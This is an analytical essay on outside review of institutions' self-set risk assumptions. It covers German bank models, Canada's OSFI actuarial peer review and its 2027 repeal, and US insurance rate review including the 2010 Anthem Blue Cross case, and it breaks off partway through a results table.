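# Independent expert review of the risk assumptions that institutions set for themselves

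## Why institutions set their own risk assumptions, and what outside review adds

In an independent expert review of risk assumptions, an outside specialist examines an institution's estimates of its own risks. Insurers estimate how many claims they will receive, pension plans estimate how long their members will live, banks estimate how many borrowers will default, nuclear operators estimate how strong an earthquake a plant may have to withstand, and AI developers estimate how much harm their models could do. A self-set assumption is a risk estimate that an institution chooses for itself and that determines its obligations or its permission to act. The institution has a stake in the estimate because a lower one usually lets it hold less money or take fewer precautions.

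Actuaries, who use statistics and financial mathematics to value uncertain future payments, make most of the estimates in insurance and pensions. An insurer's reserve is the money it must hold against claims it expects to pay. Banks must also hold capital, which is money from their owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

### What one assumption is worth

The liability of a pension plan, as the American Academy of Actuaries describes it for benefits that members have already earned, is the present value of the payments that the actuary expects the plan to make. To reach a present value the actuary needs a discount rate, the yearly rate that converts a future payment into an amount needed today:

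amount needed today = future payment ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

Suppose an institution must pay 100 million in ten years. At a discount rate of 4% it needs about 67.6 million today, and at 6% about 55.8 million. Using the higher rate reduces the sum it must hold by 11.7 million, or 17%, but doesn't change what it owes. If it sets aside the smaller sum and its investments earn only 4% a year, it will have about 82.7 million when the 100 million falls due. The effect is larger for later payments. For a payment due in thirty years, the same two rates give 30.8 million and 17.4 million.

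When the discount rate represents the return an institution expects on its investments, nobody can know the right figure in advance. In a dispute over what a coal company owed when it left a miners' pension plan, the amount depended on an actuary's expectations. Rao (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that the calculation, like any financial projection, "requires making assumptions about the future".

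### Why regulators accept an institution's own estimates

A regulator could avoid the problem by writing the assumptions itself, as American states long did by prescribing static formulas for life insurers' reserves. According to NAIC's *Principle-Based Reserving* (2022), a summary from the association of American state insurance regulators, these formulas sometimes produced excessive reserves for some products and inadequate reserves for others. Since 2017, a newer method has used the insurer's own credible experience of deaths, expenses and policyholder behaviour, considered against a wide range of economic conditions. An insurer must still hold the higher of the reserve from prescribed factors and the reserve from its own experience, so an optimistic estimate cannot take the reserve below the prescribed figure.

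*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes a similar change in bank regulation in Germany. Basel I, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital, sorted assets into a few groups and applied one fixed weight to each. A bank could therefore earn more interest by picking the riskier loans within a group, without having to hold more capital. Basel II, which took effect in 2007, allowed banks to use their own models instead. The bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns that probability into a capital requirement.

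The argument for letting institutions set their own risk assumptions is that they have more information about their risks than outsiders do. A bank has its borrowers' accounts and repayment records, and its loan officers have opinions about how well a firm is managed. A supervisor sees much less of this, and a formula that applies to every bank can use almost none of it.

### The conflict of interest

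The institution that knows most about a risk also bears the cost of a high estimate. Behn and colleagues found an unusually clean way to measure how this affects estimates. German banks moved their loans to a new system, in which a bank's own estimate of default risk set its capital requirement, one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models. For several years, then, a firm might have one loan from a bank already using the new system for that loan and another from a bank that was not. Both banks were estimating the same firm's chance of default within a year.

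Banks reported a probability of default 22 to 29% lower for the same firm in the same year when that probability determined how much capital they needed. Small differences matter a good deal because of the shape of the capital formula. At the median reported probability of 0.38%, a bank needed capital of 5.19 for every 100 lent without collateral. It would have needed 5.85 if the true probability had been 0.49%. Behn and colleagues roughly estimated that banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more, across the portfolios under the new system if actual default rates had replaced the reported probabilities.

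The gap was widest where a low estimate saved the most. Among the loans that banks rated safest, where the formula is steepest, the average reported probability of default was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. Banks with little capital to spare reported lower probabilities for the same firm than better capitalised banks. Banks also charged higher interest on loans they reported as less risky, which suggests they knew those loans were not especially safe.

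Behn and colleagues also consider more innocent explanations. If several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model is most optimistic about that borrower may offer the best terms and win the loan. That bank then accumulates loans whose risk its model underestimates, even though nobody has deliberately lowered an estimate. Behn and colleagues cannot rule out that this explains part of the pattern, though they think the interest rates are evidence against it explaining everything. The bank would be short of capital whether or not the error was deliberate, and an outside reviewer who looked only for bad faith would miss this kind of error.

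Supervisors had approved all of these models without catching the bias. Many banks ran more than 100 models, and supervisors examined them one at a time without seeing the interest rates on individual loans. The bias also entered mostly through new loans. Supervisors would have most easily noticed a drop in the reported risk of existing loans, but there was no significant drop when those loans moved to the new system.

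From 2016 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the larger banks of the euro area, re-examined internal risk models that had already been approved for use. The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 findings from 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. For the models it investigated, its corrective measures raised risk-weighted assets, which are used to set capital requirements, by 12%, or about €275 billion. That is a large correction, but the ECB was reporting on its own work, and a higher figure is not necessarily more accurate. The ECB could also order banks to change their models, a power that most outside experts lack.

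Some regulators respond by narrowing the institution's discretion, with or without an outside reviewer. American insurance regulators have adopted limits on what insurers may assume about reinvestment in their reserve calculations, as Lisay reported in *NAIC gives green light to new rules on insurer reinvestment assumptions*. In a later review article, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores how risky each asset is. They add that greater distance between banks and supervisors limits the banks' discretion. Simpler rules bring back some of the poor fit that led regulators to accept internal estimates. Having supervisors build the models might not help either, according to the 2021 paper, because banks would adapt their lending to whatever model was in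 force.

AI developers are in a similar position. A developer that writes the risk report on its own models holds most of the evidence and stands to lose if the report calls for delay. Their reviewers also have less to rely on than an actuary does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that some of its emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management.

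### Choosing, reviewing and approving

An outside expert may have any of three jobs, and the word "review" often blurs them.

Sometimes the expert chooses the assumption. In the United States, an actuary does this when an employer leaves a multiemployer pension plan and must pay its share of any shortfall. The U.S. Code's *Actuarial assumptions* section requires the assumptions to be reasonable in the aggregate and, together, to offer the actuary's best estimate of what the plan will experience, unless the plan uses assumptions that a federal agency has set by regulation. An expert who chooses the assumption need not be independent, however. Many laws require an insurer to name an appointed actuary to value its liabilities. This gives the valuation to a professional with duties of her own rather than to the managers, but she may still be the insurer's employee.

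A reviewer gives an expert opinion on a choice that someone else has made. In peer review, an expert examines the work of another expert in the same field, having taken no part in it. In validation, people who did not build a risk model test whether it is fit for its use. Validators may work in a different department of the same institution, so requiring validation does not always mean requiring outside review. Even a correct review of either kind may change nothing if the institution is free to keep its figure.

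Approving means that the institution may not use the assumption until the expert or authority consents. The German supervisors had this role. It is formally the strongest of the three, but the German evidence shows that it may achieve little when the approver must review hundreds of models and sees less of the data than the applicant does.

### Audits and product tests

A financial audit covers some of the same figures as an actuarial review but has a different aim. *Appointed Actuary* (2003), a guideline from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises insurers, distinguishes the two. The auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the financial statements as a whole contain no material misstatement. The peer reviewer examines the actuary's work more closely and gives an opinion on whether the assumptions and methods are appropriate. The reviewer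 does not have to verify the data, or to repeat the calculations in detail if the actuary's own controls are adequate. The peer review requirement based on this guideline will end on January 1, 2027, according to OSFI's *Backgrounder*.

An insurer's accounts may pass an audit even if one of its assumptions is doubtful, because the effect is small relative to the whole or because another error offsets it. An auditor can often check an entry against an invoice or a bank balance, but no existing document can confirm an assumption, because assumptions are "predictive judgments", a US Supreme Court phrase reported in a legal commentary on Mondaq. The reviewer therefore has to ask whether the estimate follows from the evidence by methods that other experts accept, and whether there was enough evidence.

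Reviewing a risk estimate also differs from testing a product. A laboratory that tests a brake measures what the brake does under stated conditions, and a second laboratory can repeat the measurement. A risk estimate may start from such results, but it also includes predictions of how often those conditions will arise in use and how much damage will follow. A reviewer has to examine these predictions because repeating the test cannot show whether they are right.

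### Four questions about any arrangement

Arrangements for outside review differ mainly in who appoints and pays the expert, which ties disqualify a candidate, when the advice is due, and what happens if the expert disagrees.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on how pollution auditors are appointed, paid and checked. The researchers ran it with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Under that system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The researchers moved a random half of 473 plants to a new system that assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings without warning,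 and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants cut their emissions.

The result held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same audit firms at work under both systems, so it did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. Because all the plants in the new system got the whole package of changes, we cannot tell which part produced the result. The finding also applies only partly to risk assumptions. The engineers could return to the same chimney, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeat the reading. Nobody can do that with a forecast of deaths in 2050, so the threat of a repeat measurement, which may have been essential in Gujarat, is mostly missing. Random assignment and payment from a common fund would still be possible.

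Rules on disqualifying ties usually start with employment and share ownership. It is harder to judge an expert who helped produce the estimate, and so would be reviewing her own work, or one whose consulting firm sells other services to the institution. In small fields, strict rules can exclude most of the people who understand the subject well, because they have at some point worked for one of the institutions concerned. Rules about a candidate's past may also miss incentives created by the appointment itself. The Gujarat auditors reported falsely without needing any earlier connection to a plant, because the plant was paying them and could hire someone else the next year.

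Outside experts can advise at different stages. A rule may require their advice before the institution decides on an assumption, or have them follow the work and comment as the estimate develops. It may require pre-release review, which ends before, or about when, the institution reports or uses the figure. Or it may allow post-release review, in which the reviewer must report by a deadline but the figure is already in use. Early advice is the easiest to act on because no one has yet published or relied on a number. But an expert who has shaped the estimate from the start is poorly placed to judge it at the end, so some arrangements need a second reviewer. After release, a correction may mean restating accounts or withdrawing something from use, and the institution has more to lose by admitting the error.

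If the expert disagrees with the institution's estimate, the institution may not have to do anything, or it may have to give written reasons for keeping its figure, or the disagreement may go to a regulator. If the estimate can't be used without the expert's consent, the institution has to change it or stop using it. The effect of the expert's disagreement depends heavily on whether the institution can simply replace the expert. Canadian law addresses that risk for appointed actuaries, who may be employees and whom the directors can remove. An actuary who resigns or is removed must give the regulator a written statement of the reasons, and a successor must ask to see that statement before accepting the job. An actuary who reports a serious problem with the company's finances and sees no suitable action must send the report to the regulator and tell the directors that she has done so.

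## Canada's peer review of insurers' actuaries, 2003 to 2026

For more than twenty years OSFI, the federal supervisor of Canadian insurers, has expected each company to hire a second actuary to review the work of its appointed actuary. The rules, set out in OSFI's Guideline E-15 on appointed actuaries, apply until the end of 2026 and cover more than 200 insurers by OSFI's count.

### Origins and revisions

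OSFI developed the scheme with the Canadian Institute of Actuaries, the national professional body, and published a draft for comment in November 2002 and the final version in September 2003. According to Investment Executive's *OSFI releases guideline on Appointed Actuaries* (2003), the purpose was to narrow the range of actuarial practice and strengthen confidence in the appointed actuary's work. The range of practice is the spread between the figures that competent actuaries would put on the same set of policies. If the range is wide, an insurer can lower its reserve by choosing an optimistic actuary, without anyone breaking a professional rule.

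From the start, each piece of work covered by the guideline had to be reviewed at least once every three years. OSFI set each company's starting date individually to avoid overloading its own staff and the available reviewers.

After eight years, OSFI thought that insurers and actuaries had generally accepted the process, but that it could help supervisors more. Canadian Underwriter's *OSFI releases final guideline for appointed actuaries* (2012) lists the weaknesses OSFI named, including the need for annual reporting on material changes in methods and assumptions. Because reviews took place only every three years, an insurer could change an assumption soon after one review and use it for most of three years before the next. The 2012 revision addressed this and dropped the review of routine work that affected neither the financial statements nor the assessment of the company's future condition.

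OSFI tightened the rules again in August 2023. Gambrill (2023) counted six revisions, including one that required the reviewer to report every year, even if nothing material had changed. Two years later OSFI announced that it would end the peer review requirement.

### The appointed actuary's work

An appointed actuary in Canada must be a Fellow of the Canadian Institute of Actuaries. The insurer's chief executive needs written permission from the Superintendent, who heads OSFI, to hold the post. The chief financial officer needs that permission and a written statement from the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts.

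The appointed actuary's main task is to value the insurer's liabilities at the end of each financial year and to state in the annual accounts whether the valuation follows accepted actuarial practice. She also does the actuarial parts of the capital calculation and reports each year on the company's expected future condition under various scenarios (called financial condition testing in Canada). Her assumptions therefore affect several results. A low estimate of future claims reduces the reserve and can also make the insurer look better capitalised than it is.

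### What the reviewer examines

The peer reviewer covers all three kinds of work. He checks that the work complies with accepted actuarial practice and OSFI's instructions, discusses the assumptions and methods with the actuary, and decides whether they suit the company's circumstances. The Canadian standards require each assumption to be "independently reasonable" as well as appropriate in combination with the others. The American pension rule described earlier requires assumptions to be reasonable in the aggregate, which leaves more room for a cautious assumption to offset an optimistic one.

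OSFI treats changes similarly. Suppose an insurer adopts a new claims model that lowers its liabilities by 40 million and, in the same year, revises an expense assumption that raises them by 38 million. The net effect is only 2 million, but the reviewer must assess each change's risk of misstatement separately. The reviewer must also acknowledge in the report that no other material changes were needed, so the review extends to assumptions the actuary left alone but should have updated. After a large economic shift or a change in tax law, for example, the reviewer looks at unchanged assumptions to which important blocks of business are highly sensitive.

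OSFI wants the reviewer to use professional judgement in deciding whether an error is large enough to matter, and to be stricter as the insurer gets closer to its capital limits. The reviewer has no fixed threshold to apply, whereas auditors often set a numerical one for the company as a whole.

The guideline is somewhat unclear about how far the reviewer must look into the data. OSFI does not require him to verify it, but does ask him to review the checks on data integrity that the external auditor has not covered. These instructions are consistent if he only has to judge whether the checks are well designed, without testing whether staff carried them out. A reviewer working that way could approve a sound method and miss an error in the policy data.

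### Assumptions from the finance department

The accounting standard IFRS 17, which in 2023 changed how insurers measure their contracts, complicated the appointed actuary's role. OSFI recognises that under this standard finance departments or other parts of management may set some of the accounting policies, methods or assumptions behind the liabilities. The actuary must then decide whether to use that work and take responsibility for it. The Canadian Institute of Actuaries expected appointed actuaries to face this decision more often than under the previous standard.

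This matters because an appointed actuary is meant to keep the valuation out of the managers' hands. OSFI responded in 2023 by extending peer review to the actuary's decisions about relying on others. The reviewer considers whether she was right to accept the finance department's work. He must also review whether that work is adequate, unless the external auditor has already done so, and discuss with her whether it suits the company's circumstances. The standard requires each assumption that the actuary selects or takes responsibility for to be reasonable. On that wording, it would not cover an assumption for which she declines responsibility, although the reviewer could still review her decision to decline.

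### When the review takes place

A full review must cover every item at least once every three years, either all at once or in stages. The reviewer must also review material changes every year. If nothing material has changed, and the reviewer agrees that nothing should have, they file a short report saying so.

For work on the financial statements, OSFI encourages pre-release review but does not require it. A review counts as pre-release if the reviewer has written the report and signed the opinion on or shortly before the day the actuary reports on the work. Filing the insurer's regulatory return with OSFI counts as reporting. An insurer that files on February 28 would need a signed opinion by that day. If it chooses post-release review, OSFI must receive the reviewer's report within 30 days, by March 30.

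Reviewers may examine the actuary's detailed report on the liabilities after its release, and OSFI does not discourage this. For financial condition testing, OSFI prefers a review before release but accepts a later one, completed by December 31, if the company's circumstances call for it.

Even pre-release review can come very late. A reviewer who signs on the day of filing meets the definition, but if he objected that morning, the insurer's accounts would already be almost finished. Whether he can influence the figure depends largely on what he and the actuary have discussed in the preceding months.

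### Who may be the reviewer

The insurer hires its own reviewer, whereas many American states allow the insurance commissioner to engage an actuary at the insurer's expense in some circumstances. OSFI expects the company to notify it promptly of its choice but does not ask to approve it. This arrangement resembles the one Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat, where polluting plants hired and paid their own auditors. Unlike those plants, a Canadian insurer must give OSFI its reasons in writing when it changes reviewers, so dropping a critical one may prompt questions.

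Candidates for reviewer must meet the same standard as the appointed actuary. They must have practised in Canada for at least three of the last six years, with at least one year of valuing Canadian liabilities and testing the financial condition of a similar insurer. They must also have experience with at least two unrelated insurers, because a reviewer who has seen only one company's assumptions can't judge whether they are unusual.

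A reviewer must not work for the insurer or its affiliates, and must not have been the insurer's employee or appointed actuary in the three years before the date of the work under review. Reviewers also must not own the insurer's shares or have any other direct investment in it, but they may hold one of its policies or own its shares through a diversified fund.

The rules about firms are looser. If the appointed actuary works for a consulting firm, no one else at that firm may review her work. But if a firm does other actuarial work for the insurer's financial statements, an actuary there who takes no part in that work may be the reviewer, even though the insurer pays his firm for the work he reviews. OSFI also prefers a reviewer from outside the external audit firm, but it allows small and simple insurers to use an actuary from that firm who is not on the audit team. He must then finish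 reviewing any audited work before the auditor gives an opinion.

An insurer must change its reviewer at least every six years, but the successor may come from the same firm, and the previous reviewer may return after three years. Two colleagues could therefore alternate and keep the appointment within their firm indefinitely. This rotation gives the actuary a second person's opinion, as OSFI wanted, but it doesn't change the firm's interest in keeping the client.

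### Advice during the year

In its criteria for a reviewer's objectivity, OSFI says it is "acceptable, and in fact expected" that the actuary will talk to the reviewer during the year about whether changes the actuary is considering would be acceptable. This seems to conflict with objectivity.

An actuary can easily drop a doubtful assumption in June, when no one has used it yet, but by February the finance department and the auditor will have relied on it. OSFI also wanted the reviewer to provide independent advice and professional education, and the reviewer's report must briefly describe how his relationship with the actuary served those aims.

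Advising the actuary during the year can make it harder for the reviewer to give an independent opinion on the result later. Suppose the actuary asks in June whether she could assume death rates 5% lower than the year before, and the reviewer tells her that this is within the usual range. If claims are running higher than expected by the end of the year and he then objects, he has to explain why he did not object in June. OSFI does not let a reviewer select assumptions for the insurer, but it is not very clear how that differs from telling the actuary which ones would pass. The mandatory change of reviewer limits the problem only slowly, since six years is long enough for one person to have advised on most of the important assumptions.

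Even so, these conversations may be where peer review is most useful. If an actuary drops an aggressive assumption after a phone call with the reviewer, the valuation improves. The reviewer's report covers the changes she made, so it need not mention the assumption she dropped. Counting the criticisms in these reports would therefore understate the value of the review, perhaps most where the reviewer and the actuary worked well together.

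### If the reviewer disagrees

Guideline E-15 contains no procedure for settling a disagreement between the reviewer and the actuary, who may keep her figure. The reviewer states whether the actuary's work complies with accepted practice and lists any recommendations for the coming year.

The reviewer's report, or a summary, goes to the insurer's audit committee at its next meeting, and OSFI receives the full text in confidence. The guideline does not provide for policyholders or investors to see it, so a critical opinion has an effect only if the directors or OSFI act on it. If OSFI agrees with a criticism that the insurer has ignored, the Superintendent can direct changes to the valuation or appoint another actuary to value the liabilities.

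### Stricter rules for mergers and transfers

OSFI asks for more independence when a life insurer wants to merge, sell substantially all of its assets or pass its policies to another company. OSFI's *Role of the Independent Actuary* (Guideline E-14, 2002) governs the actuary who reports on whether the transaction is fair to policyholders. It also applies when the Superintendent orders a separate valuation of a life insurer's liabilities.

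The company seeking approval usually hires this actuary as well, but he cannot start until OSFI gives permission. He must first confirm in writing that neither he nor his firm has worked for the companies involved in the past two years. OSFI sees a draft of his report. Policyholders usually receive the report or a summary, and they must be able to inspect the full version. If he resigns or the company dismisses him before he reports, he must consider whether OSFI ought to know why.

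The two-year restriction on independent actuaries is shorter than Guideline E-15's three-year restriction on peer reviewers, but it covers more people. The three-year restriction applies to former employees and former appointed actuaries. The two-year restriction generally applies to any actuary who has done work for the companies or whose firm has provided services to them. It oddly exempts earlier work as an external reviewer, so an actuary could spend several years discussing assumptions with an insurer's appointed actuary and still count as independent when that insurer merges.

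OSFI explains the difference by saying that policyholders rely directly on the independent actuary in a transfer, but in peer review they continue to rely on the appointed actuary, as do OSFI, managers and shareholders. On this view, the peer reviewer supports the appointed actuary's judgement rather than replacing it, which may help to explain why OSFI later thought it could do without peer reviewers.

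### The decision to end the requirement

OSFI announced on September 11, 2025 that mandatory peer review would end on January 1, 2027, as DLA Piper's *OSFI quarterly update* (2025) reported. OSFI explained in its backgrounder that peer review had helped to raise the standard of practice and narrow its range, that this objective had now been met, and that the cost to the industry exceeded the benefit to insurers' safety. OSFI expected "significant savings" but gave no amount.

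OSFI added in a news release that the change would reduce duplication, but did not say what peer review duplicated. It probably meant the external audit, since auditors often have actuaries on their teams. But in the 2023 version of the guideline, OSFI had said that an audit has a different objective and might not be enough to meet the aims of peer review. Either OSFI changed its mind in two years or it decided that the extra scrutiny was not worth paying for.

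The decision was part of a broader effort to reduce regulation. The Superintendent, Peter Routledge, described an annual search for unnecessary burden, and OSFI linked the September releases to the federal government's 60-day review of red tape. Fasken's *OSFI Quarterly Release* (2025) reports that OSFI had already told the industry in August that it would narrow or reschedule some supervisory reviews and cancel some data collections left over from the pandemic.

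OSFI kept the requirement through 2026 because insurers had only recently adopted IFRS 17 and OSFI thought reviews would still add value during that period. The Superintendent can still request a peer review after the rule ends, but the announcement contains no criteria for doing so. The reviewers' reports were partly meant to help OSFI judge an insurer's soundness. Without them, OSFI must find other ways to identify actuaries whose work needs another review.

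British Columbia followed on April 28, 2026. The provincial supervisor, BC Financial Services Authority (BCFSA), had adopted OSFI's guideline for insurers incorporated in the province. BCFSA's *Guideline E-15* (2026) ends the peer review expectation on the same day as the federal rule. BCFSA also keeps the power to request a review. It told insurers with reviews scheduled for the fiscal year ending in 2026 to go ahead with them. This clarification helps because a company whose year ends on December 31 will not finish its valuation until after the repeal takes effect.

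### Model review from May 2027

On the day it announced the repeal, OSFI also published a new version of *Guideline E-23*, its rules on the risk that a financial institution's models are wrong. The existing version applies only to deposit-taking institutions, as Fasken notes, and the new one adds insurers when it takes effect on May 1, 2027. Federal insurers will therefore be subject to neither the general peer review requirement nor the new model rules for the first four months of 2027.

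The definition of a model is deliberately broad and includes judgmental assumptions as well as statistical techniques. OSFI confirms that traditional actuarial models are within the scope, though pension plans are not. An insurer must rate the risk of each model and have someone independent of its development assess whether it is conceptually sound and performs well. The reviewer must examine the model's inputs, methods and assumptions, so much of an appointed actuary's work will still be reviewed.

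OSFI, however, allows institutions to use internal reviewers or objective third parties, and the insurer's own risk rating determines how frequent and thorough their reviews are. During the consultation, some institutions complained that they might have hundreds of models to validate and asked how often they must validate them. Munipalle declined to set an interval in *Guideline E-23*, a letter replying to such comments. A peer reviewer must currently cover everything within three years.

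The new guideline is stricter about timing. Under Munipalle's letter, a model change should be approved before an institution uses it, although the institution may allow exceptions for limited and specific applications while validation is unfinished. Peer review of the financial statements could always come afterwards. Insurers will move from an outside reviewer who may report afterwards to a reviewer who may be the modeller's colleague but should normally finish before the change is used. Supervisors approved the German bank models discussed earlier before they were used, and the models still understated risk, which suggests that early review isn't enough by itself.

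OSFI has not presented model review as a substitute for peer review. Hinz and Munipalle (2025) described the two guidelines separately in *Theresa Hinz, Executive Director of Policy and Risk Response and Amar Munipalle*, a speech about the September releases. A model reviewer asks whether a model is fit for its purpose, while a peer reviewer asks whether the actuary reached an appropriate figure for a particular insurer in a particular year.

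### Had peer review done its work?

OSFI's reasoning is plausible, and OSFI has read the reviews, which outsiders have not. If actuaries once valued similar policies very differently, two decades of discussing their work with reviewers who had worked at other insurers could well have narrowed the differences. New actuaries would then learn the accepted practice through training and professional standards. OSFI kept the reviews going while IFRS 17 was new, which fits this account because a second opinion is most useful before actuaries have settled on a common approach. Other protections also remain, including the external audit and the appointed actuary's duty to report serious problems.

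OSFI has published almost nothing to support the case. The backgrounder, news release and speech contain no estimate of what insurers paid for reviews, no count of the problems that reviewers found, and no example of a valuation that changed as a result. With more than 200 insurers on a three-year cycle, OSFI might expect around 70 full reviews a year, or somewhat fewer because affiliated companies share a reviewer. Those reviews are a large body of evidence on how far actuaries' assumptions differ. The European Central Bank, by comparison, published the number of findings from its re-examination of bank models and the effect on capital requirements.

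There is little sign of consultation either. Hinz and Munipalle mentioned public feedback on the new capital rules and on the model guideline, but none on peer review. OSFI's *Property and Casualty Sector Consultation 2024-25* (2025) reports interviews with 32 senior insurance executives in early 2025, a few months before the announcement. They complained at length about the volume, pace and cost of regulation, in words such as "onerous" and "overwhelming", but none of the published findings mentions actuarial peer review. Asked what OSFI should improve, they most often mentioned the regulatory burden. One of their suggestions for reducing it was that OSFI should concentrate on matters that affect solvency, and the adequacy of an insurer's reserves is plainly one of those. The general complaint about burden is therefore poor evidence against this particular rule. However, the interviews don't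 show that insurers wanted to keep the reviews, because they covered only property and casualty insurers and, according to the report, can't represent that whole sector.

Peer review may still be necessary even if the range of practice has narrowed. Actuaries may stay close to common practice partly because they know a reviewer will ask about any departure from it. A narrow range also doesn't rule out error, since a whole profession can underestimate the same trend. And narrowing the range was only one of the objectives. The first objective in the 2023 guideline was to help OSFI assess whether insurers are safe and sound, a task that recurs with each year's accounts.

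A lack of insurer failures would not show whether peer review had prevented trouble or had never been needed. Some of the executives interviewed for OSFI cited the lack of failures among property and casualty insurers as evidence of good regulation generally.

OSFI phased in the first reviews company by company after 2003, so some insurers had a reviewer while others were still waiting. Behn and colleagues used a similar staggered change to measure how German banks reported risk. OSFI could have tested the effect of the reviews by comparing how well the two groups' reserves matched the claims they eventually paid, though the comparison would have been imperfect unless it had chosen the order at random. The repeal doesn't allow such a comparison because it applies to every federal insurer on the same day. British Columbia's insurers might have served as a comparison group if the province had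 kept the rule for a few years longer.

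## American state insurance law and the choice of reviewing actuary

Canadian insurers hired their own reviewers under one federal guideline. In the United States, each state regulates insurance, generally through an insurance commissioner, and the states have several ways of choosing the actuary who checks an insurer's estimates. Some checks concern reserves and others concern rates, the prices an insurer charges. Rates are checked because in some kinds of insurance the company must file a price increase with the state, along with the estimates that justify it.

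A reviewer of rates has to look for overestimates of future claims, which help an insurer raise its prices, while a reviewer of reserves has to look for underestimates, which let the insurer hold a smaller reserve.

### Who reviews a rate increase

The California Insurance Code requires a health insurer to hire its own independent actuary to certify whether a rate increase is reasonable. If the actuary finds the increase unreasonable, he must still certify that the insurer's justification uses accurate and sound actuarial assumptions and methods. This odd wording seems to allow for an increase that is based on sound calculations but is still too high.

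The definition of independence bars health insurers and their trade associations from owning or controlling the actuary's firm, and bars anyone from being a director or employee of both the firm and an insurer. It doesn't mention past employment or other paid work, so a consulting firm that earns most of its income from one insurer could certify that insurer's rates. These provisions also don't allow the commissioner to set the rates.

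For long-term care insurance, which pays for help with daily living as well as nursing, the state selects the reviewers. A separate section of the California Insurance Code allows the commissioner to use actuaries on the department's staff and, if there are too few, to contract with independent ones. An independent actuary must belong to the American Academy of Actuaries, the national professional association, and have at least five years' experience in pricing long-term care insurance. Staff actuaries must have the same background or be qualified to sign a formal actuarial opinion.

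If both kinds of actuary are available, the insurer may generally choose between them, although the department can insist on an independent one. The insurer pays for an independent actuary's work and so has some say in who reviews it, but it cannot dismiss a critical reviewer and hire another. The code does not define independence for these actuaries, but it requires the commissioner to write regulations that avoid conflicts of interest. The section deals only with who reviews an application and gives the reviewer no power to reject it.

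The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Review of filing; "qualified independent actuary" defined* (2023) lets the commissioner require an independent actuary to review all or part of an insurer's profits report, including the insurer's estimate of what unsettled claims will finally cost. An insurer can make its profits look smaller by setting that estimate high. Because the review concerns profits rather than a proposed price, it has no deadline tied to a new rate and can't stop a rate increase.

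To qualify, a person or firm must bill at least $5 million a year and must not have worked for the insurer in the previous three years. The three-year test excludes far more candidates than California's definition does, because it covers any work by the firm. The size test was presumably meant to find firms that can afford to lose a client. But a large firm may still hope to win the insurer's business next year, and a small specialist firm with no ties to any insurer would not qualify.

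*Effective Rate Review in Arizona's Individual Market* (Tomczyk, 2011) advised Arizona's insurance department on other states' practices. More than 30 states had the power to approve or reject rates for individual health insurance. In most of them, a rate counted as approved if the state did nothing within a fixed period, usually 30 to 60 days, though two states allowed 90 days and one allowed 120. Arizona let insurers use a new rate as soon as they had filed it. Its department lacked the staff to examine the estimates behind the rates, so it checked that the filing was complete and relied on an actuary's certificate that the rates were lawful.

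New federal rules in 2011 made rate increases of 10% or more subject to review, but an insurer could go ahead with an unreasonable increase unless state law forbade it. The rules did not require the reviewer to be an actuary. Some states sent every filing to an actuary, while others had an examiner run standard tests and referred only the unusual filings.

Even where a state can reject a filing, the reviewing actuary does not make the decision. In a 2012 discussion draft, *Regulatory Filings For Health Plan Entities*, the Actuarial Standards Board, which sets standards for American actuaries, asked whether actuaries needed guidance for cases where a commissioner might approve rates that the state's own actuary considered too low, or reject rates that the actuary considered adequate.

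### Anthem Blue Cross in 2010

Anthem Blue Cross, which had about 800,000 individual policyholders in California, filed in January 2010 for rate increases averaging 25.4% and as high as 39%. After a public outcry, the insurance commissioner, Steve Poizner, ordered an outside review, and the state hired a firm called Axene Health Partners to conduct it. The review took ten weeks, and Anthem agreed to postpone the increase until May 1 (Insurance Journal, 2010).

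They had to decide whether the new prices met California's rule on the lifetime loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to medical claims over the whole life of a type of policy:

lifetime loss ratio = (past claims + expected claims) ÷ (past premiums + expected premiums)

The ratio of expected claims to premiums had to be at least 70%. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthem Blue Cross withdraws request for rate hikes* (2010), the state could block a rate increase on individual policies only if it failed this test. An insurer that overestimates its future claims raises the ratio and can then pass the test with a larger rate increase.

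Axene, Fritz and colleagues (2010), in *Review Of Anthem Blue Cross 2010 Rate Increases*, found that Anthem had mistakenly counted the ageing of its members twice. Anthem assumed that its claims per member were growing by 19.8% a year. That figure already included the growth that comes from members getting older, but Anthem also added ageing separately elsewhere in its projection. After correcting this and some smaller errors, the reviewers put the growth at 16.7%.

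Both rates look high partly because they include the effect of fixed deductibles, the amounts that patients pay before the insurer pays anything. If a treatment's price rises from $1,000 to $1,100 and the patient still pays the first $500, the insurer's cost rises by 20%. Without that effect, the corrected growth was 14.0%.

Anthem had also started its projection from too high a level of claims. Correcting this lowered the starting level for its SmartSense plans by 7.6%. Together, the corrections reduced SmartSense's lifetime loss ratio from 75.2% to 67.9%, below the legal minimum. Anthem's other seven groups of plans still met the minimum.

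The reviewers then calculated how much Anthem could raise its prices and still reach the loss ratios in its own filing. The average increase fell from 25.4% to 15.2%, or to 14.5% with the reviewers' own assumptions. The law didn't require Anthem to make this cut. California could have blocked the SmartSense increase, but Anthem could legally have gone ahead with the other increases. It withdrew the whole filing instead, and Poizner said the company had admitted its mistakes.

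Axene and colleagues worked from documents and written answers, without speaking to Anthem's staff. They found no sign that Anthem had tried to mislead them. They also gave a wide range of assumptions they would have accepted as reasonable. The table shows the results for five of the eight groups of plans and the increases Anthem requested when it filed again in June.

| Plan | First request | Reviewers' best estimate | Reviewers' reasonable range | Revised request |
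|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartSense | 22.7% | 5.8% | 2.7% to 14.9% | 14.7% |
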